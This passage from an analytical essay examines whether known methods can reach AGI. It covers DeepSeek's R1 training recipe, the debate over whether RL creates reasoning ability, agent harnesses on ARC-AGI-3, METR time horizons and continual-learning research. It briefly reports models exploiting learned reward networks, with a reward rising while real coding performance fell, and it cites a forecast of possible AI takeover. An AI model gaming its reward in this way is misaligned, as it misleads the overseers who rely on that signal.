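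There is also a risk of counting the transformer twice, because much of the historical 3× a year may be the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, and the methods of 2022 already include the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that use *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The series gains about 63% a year over LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. Forethought thinks the second comparison is too pessimistic, because later studies found that mixture of experts gives gains of 7× or even 20×, and that these gains increase with scale.

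A forecaster who uses 3× for the future therefore assumes either that researchers will find more changes with growing benefits, or that data and post-training will make up the difference. The recent estimates favour an assumption of this kind, since progress was still fast in the period that MIRI studied, when the transformer was already standard. Reasoning training alone gave about 10× on some tests. A forecaster who assumed that methods would stay as they were in 2022 would have missed this gain, whether it came from a new insight or from more engineering.

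Holding one factor fixed would also affect the other. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that if compute had never become cheaper, most of the clever algorithms would not have appeared, because researchers find them through trial and error, which would have been too expensive. The table is a useful way to divide up the progress, but it doesn't establish what caused it.

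### Where the measure breaks down

A technique's measured gain also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's review of the image-recognition work points out that new algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because old models can reach it with a little more compute, but seem to explain nearly all the progress when the target is hard. For the same reason, multiplying the transformer's gain on text prediction by the 10× gain from reasoning training on science questions does not give a measure of total progress.

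A large gain also needn't come from a deep idea. The Chinchilla correction gave a 3.7× gain because developers had been using the wrong exponent, and filtering web pages was worth more than six years of public improvements to training recipes. Conversely, an important idea may produce almost no gain. Many changes to large networks mainly keep training from breaking down, so they make a bigger run possible without reducing the compute a small one needs. RLHF also did not make pretraining more efficient.

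The most serious problem arises when the old method can't reach the target at all. Suppose its loss levels off at 2.2:

$$L_{\text{old}}(C) = 2.2 + aC^{-0.1}.$$

Moving the target from 2.3 to 2.21 makes the remaining distance to 2.2 ten times smaller and the compute needed $10^{10}$ times larger. At 2.2 or below, no amount of compute is enough, so $C_{\text{old}}$ doesn't exist and the gain is undefined. Even well above 2.2, reaching the target may require a run that nobody could carry out. Epoch AI warns that a very large gain can correspond to more pretraining than the world's supply of text allows.

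Sceptics claim that current methods have this kind of ceiling. If they are right that these methods can't learn some ability at any scale, such as picking up a new job from a few weeks' experience, then there is no finite $R$ to put into the sum, though every row of the table assumes one. Years of measured gains on other abilities wouldn't refute them, because a method can come to need thousands of times less compute for what it already does and still have the same ceiling. But a flat stretch of the curve wouldn't prove them right either, because at any budget people can afford, a method that needs $10^{10}$ times more compute to learn the ability looks much the same as one that will never learn it.

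## Do reasoning models count as a new insight?

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024 but didn't publish its training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe of its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and little of it was new. Researchers still disagree about what the training does to a model, and that question matters more for prosaic AGI than whether the methods are new. If reinforcement learning (RL) only draws out what a model learned in pretraining, then pretraining limits how far the method can go, but known methods may go a good deal further if RL creates new abilities.

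### The recipe, step by step

DeepSeek trained two models. R1 was the product. R1-Zero was the experiment behind it, in which DeepSeek used nothing but RL after pretraining. The steps for R1-Zero were:

1. Take a base model. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. It skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions, because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.
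2. Sample solutions. At each training step the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer, with no advice on how to reason.
3. Check the answers automatically. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, and following the format earned a separate reward.
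4. Compare each solution with the others for the same question. A solution that scores above the group's average has a positive *advantage*, and one that scores below it has a negative advantage.
5. Update the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write solutions with positive advantages and less likely to write the rest.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which makes about 5.3 million attempted solutions. The reward never depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

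For a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and all 16 follow the format, so the format reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct solution gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.43 \approx 1.7$, and each wrong one gets about $-0.6$. If only one solution is correct, its advantage rises to 3.9, so a rare success has a bigger effect on the weights. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

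The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

- $q$ is a question, $o_i$ is the $i$-th solution to it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled solutions.
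- $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes that solution, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same probability under the weights that produced the sample. A ratio $\rho_i$ of 1.1 means the solution has become 10% more likely.
- The clip limits how much one batch can change the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good solution has no further effect once it is 20% more likely than before.
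- $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set $\beta$ at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the whole run.

This algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network about as large as the model being trained to predict the reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. In DeepSeek's comparison on a mathematics benchmark, a carefully tuned PPO nearly matched GRPO. The new algorithm therefore reduced the computing resources needed for training, but it probably wasn't what made the model reason.

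### What DeepSeek reported

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek describes a sudden increase in "wait" as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. The increase came after about step 8,000, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length at step 8,200, so the higher limit may explain part of the increase.

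R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added readable examples, more fine-tuning and a second round of RL. The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chatbot built on the same base.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
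| Codeforces (percentile among human programmers) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |

The gain on real software faults was small. DeepSeek says it had used little RL there because checking such work takes a long time. It estimates that the RL runs and the fine-tuning data cost $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That doesn't include training the base model.

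The base model mattered a lot. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but these models kept failing to improve meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, they tended to repeat themselves.

### Where the parts came from

Every main part of the recipe has a published ancestor:

- 2016, AlphaGo: the Go program combined neural networks with search.
- 2017, expert iteration: Anthony, Tian and Barber turned this into a training loop. Search finds a better move than the network would have chosen, the network learns to choose it directly, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero used much the same loop later that year.
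- 2021, scratchpads: Nye and colleagues trained language models to write out intermediate steps, for example in long addition.
- January 2022, chain-of-thought prompting: Wei and colleagues got models to reason in steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.
- March 2022, self-taught reasoning: in a method called STaR, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write reasoning for many questions, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the process.
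- 2022–2023, step-by-step verification: Uesato and colleagues, then Lightman and colleagues, trained reward models to judge each step of a solution as well as its answer.

STaR is by far the closest precedent to DeepSeek's R1-Zero. R1-Zero also learned from wrong solutions, which STaR throws away, and it was given no worked examples, whereas STaR began with a few in the prompt. The other differences are mostly of scale. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per solution, and its base model was much stronger than any that Zelikman and colleagues had.

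DeepSeek also tried two techniques that it later dropped. The first was training with a search like AlphaGo's, but there are vastly more ways to continue a text than a game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a network to judge half-finished solutions well enough to guide the search. The second was rewarding individual steps, but DeepSeek found that steps are hard to define and to mark, and that models learn to exploit the network that marks them. The version that worked was simpler than several of the earlier methods it built on, much as Sutton's bitter lesson would suggest.

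### Whether RL creates ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that RL only draws out what the base model already has. They used a measure called *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. To estimate it, researchers sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ right ones, and compute the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are not all wrong. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the formula, which is then averaged over problems:

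$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

An invented example with two problems shows why $k$ matters. A base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves both almost every time, while the trained model solves only the first.

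Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared open base models, with up to 32 billion weights, with versions that other researchers had trained by RL. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

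Lucky guesses could explain some of this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has about a 23% chance of hitting it at least once in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore checked solutions by hand. The base model had solved six of the hardest AIME problems, not counting one ambiguous case, and five of the six had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

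Their other evidence is weaker. They showed that the base model assigns high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems. They also left open whether a model trained with much longer RL would overtake the base model.

Even if they are right, the ability isn't of much use before RL, because somebody who doesn't know the answer can't pick the one correct solution out of 256. They could take a majority vote instead, but with 64 attempts per problem, that raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

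In its account of R1, DeepSeek partly agrees with Yue and colleagues. It says that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that V3-Base had seen a great deal of reasoning in mathematical text and code. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from o1, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version of Qwen2-Math-7B that its developers had tuned in the ordinary way. So the method doesn't depend on examples from earlier reasoning models, though the web also contains many worked solutions in which people reconsider their steps.

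Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model did raise a model's score above the base model's at every $k$. DeepSeek got 72.6% on AIME by distilling R1 into a 32-billion-weight model and only 47.0% by running RL on that model directly. But R1 got its skill from RL on a larger base model, so these results leave open where the larger model's ability came from.

### Replies and later results

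ProRL, a 2025 study, reached the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues. As *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises it, prolonged RL made some problems solvable that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) similarly reports that a fair number of the problems a base model failed 256 times in a row became solvable during training. The model lost the ability to solve other problems as training went on too long, which hid the gain in the overall score.

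Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will fail 256 in a row about 60% of the time, so some such problems would look newly solvable in a second round of 256 attempts, even without training. Chance is a less plausible explanation for another result from the same study. Restricting training updates to the hardest problems raised the overall score at 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

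Several other results from 2026 support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after RL. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, and on average about one attempt in four was right. The paper concludes that short RL mostly draws out existing ability, while sustained RL can add modest real improvements. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that RL changes a model's choices at only a few points, where the base model is uncertain how to continue, and that it mostly promotes continuations the base model already favoured. Fine-tuning at just those points, without RL, matched RL on mathematics benchmarks with a tiny fraction of the compute. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests a method that needs even less compute,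 starting every answer with the same one or two well-chosen tokens.

In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the matter as debated. Part of the trouble is that the two sides may be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose that a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is

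$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027,$$

or about one in 38,000, and 256 attempts would nearly always fail. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the chance becomes $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was out of reach for any practical purpose.

This also explains a theoretical limit that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports. If a base model can never produce a right answer, no method in this family can make progress, because there is nothing to reward. In practice the limit is gradual. With 16 attempts at a question, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. As training makes a model more reliable, it sometimes solves harder problems and can learn from them. *Curriculum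 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

Most of these studies examined short training runs on small models, which are probably better described as drawing out abilities the model already has. That description is a weaker guide to the much longer runs behind commercial models, where many small gains in reliability can multiply. But even those gains have to start near something the base model can do. None of these results requires a new idea about intelligence, and if Yue and colleagues are right, most of the reasoning was already there after pretraining.

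### Same scaling or a new paradigm

Amodei thinks RL scales just as pretraining did, and he sees reasoning models as a continuation of the same approach. He told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that it can't. If that transfer is large, the lack of an automatic checker for most human work is a smaller obstacle to the recipe than it seems. Anthropic hasn't published its evidence for the transfer.

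Shah and colleagues at DeepMind place chatbots and reasoning models "on the same spectrum" and treat reasoning models as chatbots with somewhat higher capabilities. But they are classifying risks, and two systems can pose similar risks even if they work quite differently. Their definition of the current paradigm also makes it hard to place reasoning models outside it, because its examples include deep RL combined with search when the system is in use.

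Others have emphasised how reasoning models differ from earlier ones. OpenAI restarted its model numbering at one with o1 and presented longer thinking as a second way to use compute to make models more capable. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, called o1's successor, o3, a genuine breakthrough in December 2024 because it could adapt to unfamiliar puzzles, which earlier GPT models could not. In his review of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described RL with checkable rewards as a major new stage of training.

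These three positions could all be right, because they are about different things. Amodei was talking about the shape of the scaling curves, Chollet about what the finished system could do, and Karpathy about how companies spend their compute. None of them claimed that somebody had discovered a new principle of intelligence.

### The verdict on each test

The table grades reasoning models from the standpoint of November 2016.

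| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Partly new | Christiano's list of ingredients had RL at its centre but didn't include a written chain of thought. |
| Runnable code | Mostly old | An engineer could have written the RL loop. It would have failed without a base model that sometimes got the answer right, and nobody had one. |
| Alignment | Old | A program calculates the reward from the answer. Christiano was already worried about RL on easily calculated rewards. |
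| Explanation | Slightly new | It was surprising that rewarding only the answer led a model to recheck its work. Researchers still don't agree on why it does. |
| Ancestry | Small step | Reasoning models share pretraining with ordinary chatbots, and most share RLHF too. |
| Compute | Medium step | Epoch AI's central estimate is a gain of about 10×, which is near the low end of the estimates for the transformer. |

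The verdict on alignment is the most surprising. RLHF had partly replaced easily calculated rewards with human judgment, and reasoning models brought calculated rewards back. DeepSeek chose fixed rules to score mathematics and code because models learn to exploit a learned reward. When it trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. A safety researcher who had prepared in 2016 for powerful RL on simple rewards would have recognised R1-Zero more easily than ChatGPT. But she might not have expected it to write out its reasoning in English, and someone who thinks this makes AI much easier to supervise could reasonably change the verdict to "partly new".

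The result of the compute comparison depends on which problems the researchers choose. In the example where RL raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 99%, it multiplies the chance of solving a problem with $n$ steps by $1.1^n$, which is 2.6× for 10 steps and about 14,000× for 100. The same training could therefore look like a minor improvement on short problems but a major advance on long ones.

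The answer depends on whether reasoning models are judged by their parts or their results. The parts are old, so the models score low on the code and ancestry tests, but they are more impressive when judged by what they can do. Christiano's wording concerns the ideas that builders needed, and on that reading a reasoning model is still prosaic.

### Whether anyone predicted the method

Christiano predicted in 2016 that developers would probably need RL to get past human level, but he didn't describe this method. He came closer in 2017, when he noted that AlphaGo Zero resembled his proposal for training AI. In both, a system uses extra computation to reach better answers than it could give immediately, then learns to give those answers directly. He offered the proposal as a way to keep AI aligned, not as a forecast of how companies would train language models.

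By March 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had built and published the essential loop. Anyone listing candidate methods that summer could have included it, but they would have had much more trouble predicting that it would beat search and step-by-step rewards, which looked at least as promising. DeepSeek found this out by trying all three, and Christiano didn't count that kind of learning as a new insight.

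## Do agents, memory and learning on the job need a new insight?

A reasoning model by itself retains nothing from the questions it answers. Companies have turned such models into agents mostly by adding ordinary software, and these agents can now complete long, well-defined tasks. They still can't reliably get better at a particular job over several months, the way a new employee does. Critics cite this ability, called *continual learning*, more often than any other as something known methods can't provide.

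### The agent loop

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its system billed some customers twice. The work goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the context, which contains general instructions, descriptions of the tools, the request and any notes from earlier sessions.
2. The model reads all this, writes some private reasoning and ends with a tool call, such as a database query for duplicate payments.
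3. The scaffold runs the query.
4. The scaffold adds the reasoning, the query and the result to the context, then runs the model again on the longer text.
5. If the model finds something worth keeping, it can call a tool that writes a note to a file.
6. When the context is nearly full, the model summarises the work so far and the scaffold replaces the older text with the summary. Developers call this *compaction*.
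7. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or when the budget runs out.

With $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, $r_t$ for the reasoning, $a_t$ for the tool call and $o_t$ for the result, steps 2 to 4 are

$$(r_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad o_t = \text{tool}(a_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + (r_t, a_t, o_t).$$

Everything the agent finds out about the billing system goes into $c$ or the notes. The weights $\theta$ have no subscript because they stay the same throughout.

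The loop, the file storage and the check on length are ordinary software, and a competent programmer could write a basic version in an afternoon. The model learns in training how to choose which query to run, what to write down and what to leave out of a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models in the same setup it deploys them in, which keeps earlier reasoning in the context and summarizes the conversation when it grows too long.

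This is close to the simple add-ons that Christiano imagined in 2016. The memory can be just a text file. But much of the skill in using it is in the model's weights, so the same file would have been nearly useless to a model from 2019.

Agents can also write some of their own scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Astra could run its own code while it played unfamiliar puzzle games. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. By the end it had a small library of skills for that game, with no change to its weights.

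### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show

Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different *harnesses*, the scaffolds that testers put around a model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort:

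| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, while investigating why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

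The extra 37 points came from software that saved work Astra had already done. Astra's weights were the same under both harnesses, so the gain didn't require a new idea about intelligence. The 62.7% score greatly understated what Astra could learn in an unfamiliar world.

Better software doesn't explain everything, though. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, but scored only 38.3%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI ran that test itself on public puzzles, while Astra's scores come from a set that ARC Prize keeps partly private. Still, most of the gap between the two models probably comes from training. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that software can matter more. It reports that an agent scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is weak evidence because the figure comes from the scaffold's own makers.

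With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI at learning from little experience. But each game is a small, closed world with fixed rules, and Astra needs to retain what it learns only until the game ends. Its weights don't change between games, so the test can show that it learns quickly within a context, but not that its learning can accumulate over a career.

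### What the time horizons show

Time horizons measure longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method: researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$ and the agent's 50% horizon is $h$, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

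where $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is one half. A 50% horizon can sound more impressive than it is: with a horizon of 40 hours and $\beta = 1$, an agent would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of 10 hours or less.

Faisal reports that horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months in METR's November update, which put Astra's horizon at about a working week. The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. In METR's January version, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), researchers had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Under that version, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty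 and colleagues (2026) still describe the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of the November update.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of one 40-hour working week could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. He couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend itself.

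The bigger problem is that the tasks differ from real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledged in its original paper. A computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize the agent for a mistake. Real work is harder for agents. From March to October 2026, OpenAI's agents raised their success rate on the company's own research tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Since they still failed at just over half of those lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work is probably around three hours or less, which is less than a tenth of the working week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

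Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. METR found a similar weakness in its November tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

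There are at least two possible explanations for those failures. RL is hard to apply where nobody can quickly check the answer, so the models may have had less practice at this kind of work. Or the work may depend on things that staff learn over months, such as which evaluations METR has already tried and why they were disappointing. The remedy for the first problem is better training data. The second is what Patel and others mean when they say that something is missing.

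### Patel's video editor and Amodei's reply

Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Its author thinks the gap between people and AI may be larger in this ability than in almost any other, and that researchers spent years on the wrong version of the problem.

Patel argues from his experience as an employer. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's preferences, and they are much better at the job after six months. He has also spent years trying to build tools from language models for text-only tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rates the models' work seven out of ten, but says he can't help them improve as he could a person, and he still hires people for this work.

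He also argues that if models already had the necessary abilities and companies were merely slow to adopt them, AI should be easier to take on than a new employee. A model can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and an employer who has tested one copy can hire a thousand more. Yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, so he concludes that the models must lack something. This is good evidence of a gap, but not that the gap is continual learning, because employers would also keep paying people if models were unreliable or clumsy with ordinary software.

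Amodei argued in February 2026 that two existing abilities may be enough. Pretraining and RL give a model far broader knowledge than any employee has, and the model can learn the particulars of a job from its context. He described this as a somewhat weaker and shorter version of human learning on the job, and said a million tokens can amount to days or weeks of human reading. His best example was programming, where Anthropic's users rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei replied that this supported his point, because a model given such a record learns in context what would take a person six months.

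A rough calculation suggests that the amount of text isn't the main obstacle. An editor who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day for 120 working days handles 2.4 million words, or about 3.2 million tokens, which is only about three times the context window of Claude Fable 5.2. This leaves out everything the editor sees besides text. But somebody has to record the conversations, and the model has to use them well. Patel noted that people find models get worse when the context is very long. Amodei attributed this to developers training on shorter contexts than they later offer. He called longer contexts an engineering problem, mainly one of storing the intermediate results that the model keeps for every token.

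He also said there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning proper within a year or two, and gave roughly even odds that an AI would be able to match Patel's experienced editor within one to three years. Christiano doesn't seem to expect a long delay either. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, in a November 2026 interview with Patel, predicted very rapid progress very soon, with an AI takeover possible in 6 to 12 months. A forecast that short leaves little time for anyone to discover a new theory of learning first.

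### Sutton's objection

Patel paraphrased Sutton as objecting that a true learner wouldn't need specially built training environments. Patel raised this against Amodei's position, asking why companies pay for environments that teach models to use one particular office program if models already learn so well in context.

Amodei answered that variety in training helps a model generalise, as it did in pretraining. He recalled giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern. It was in effect doing a crude linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do.

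If Amodei is right, models should need less special training for each new program than for the last, and eventually none, whereas if Sutton is right, they should keep needing new environments for as long as people write new software. Astra's efficiency in unfamiliar games is slight evidence for Amodei's view. But even if models did need every environment, that would show only that they learn less efficiently than people. A company with enough money could still build the environments, so Sutton's objection is stronger as a claim about what intelligence is than as a forecast that known methods will fail.

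### Why imitation might not be enough

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more specific argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. People learn throughout their lives by changing the connections in their brains. A language model learns largely by imitating people, but its weights are fixed once training ends. Byrnes argues that the model therefore cannot imitate lifelong learning, because it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes without making any.

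In a discussion under the post, he illustrates this with linear algebra. He imagines training a model on text without the subject or anything that depends on it, then putting the best textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model won't be able to answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Each layer of a network can build only on the layers below it, so the model has a limited number of steps to make sense of the page before it writes the next token. It then starts again from the first layer with the same weights. A human student would spend weeks on the textbook, and her brain would change as she read.

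Another participant replied that a model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. It can write down what it has worked out, and its lowest layers can take that as input on the next pass. RL could teach it to write explanations suited to how it processes text. Since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, a note of 500 tokens could carry up to about 8,300 bits. Byrnes answered that such a note only adds another page to the textbooks, which already contain good explanations.

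So they disagree about whether any text could let a model use a deep new concept in a single pass, and nobody has run the experiment. Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 slightly supports the reply. It invented a compact notation for unfamiliar game mechanics, kept it in its notes and used it to plan later moves. But the notation described lengths, rotations and coordinates, which Astra had already learned in training. Linear algebra would need several layers of new concepts, each building on the last. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, but a new proof doesn't necessarily involve new concepts.

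Byrnes and Patel are also worried about different abilities. An editor who learns that Patel dislikes long pauses is applying concepts she already had, and a model with a good set of notes might be able to do the same. An AI could therefore replace Patel's editor and still fail Byrnes's experiment. The other participant suggested that an AI could even automate AI research without passing the experiment, since the field has plenty of unexploited ideas that need no new concepts.

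Byrnes allows that AI might learn continually if ordinary code collected new data and retrained the model in a loop. The learning would then come from the loop, not from imitation, which is compatible with prosaic AGI.

### Ways to make the weights change

Developers could already update a model's weights after every working day by running more gradient descent, but this can cause *catastrophic forgetting*. Many skills depend on the same weights, so a change that stores something new can damage what the model learned before. Most recent proposals try to add knowledge without this damage.

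The simplest method is to train the model further on carefully prepared text. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that uses a second model to turn new facts into synthetic news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. The researchers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, which no model could have seen before. With Synapse, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% with one of the best alternative methods. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, and looking these up in a database still worked better.

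Doc-to-LoRA, published by the company Sakana AI in February 2026, avoids the wait for training. It builds on *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ and $A$ eight numbers wide, the correction needs 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Gradient descent normally finds $B$ and $A$ over many steps. Sakana instead trained a second network to produce them in one step from what the model has just read. A commenter on Byrnes's post offered this as evidence against him, and Byrnes replied that it was a cool idea but not "real" continual learning.

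Google's researchers have gone further and changed the model's structure. In their Nested Learning work of November 2025, they proposed a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, so that fast blocks hold recent information and slow ones hold durable knowledge. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented a schedule for moving information from the fast blocks to the slow ones, which they call sleep. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model takes in new material while "awake" and stores it in the fast blocks. It then stops taking input and copies the material into previously dormant parts of the network, to avoid overwriting what it already knows. Finally, it generates practice examples that mix different subjects, filters them and trains on the rest.

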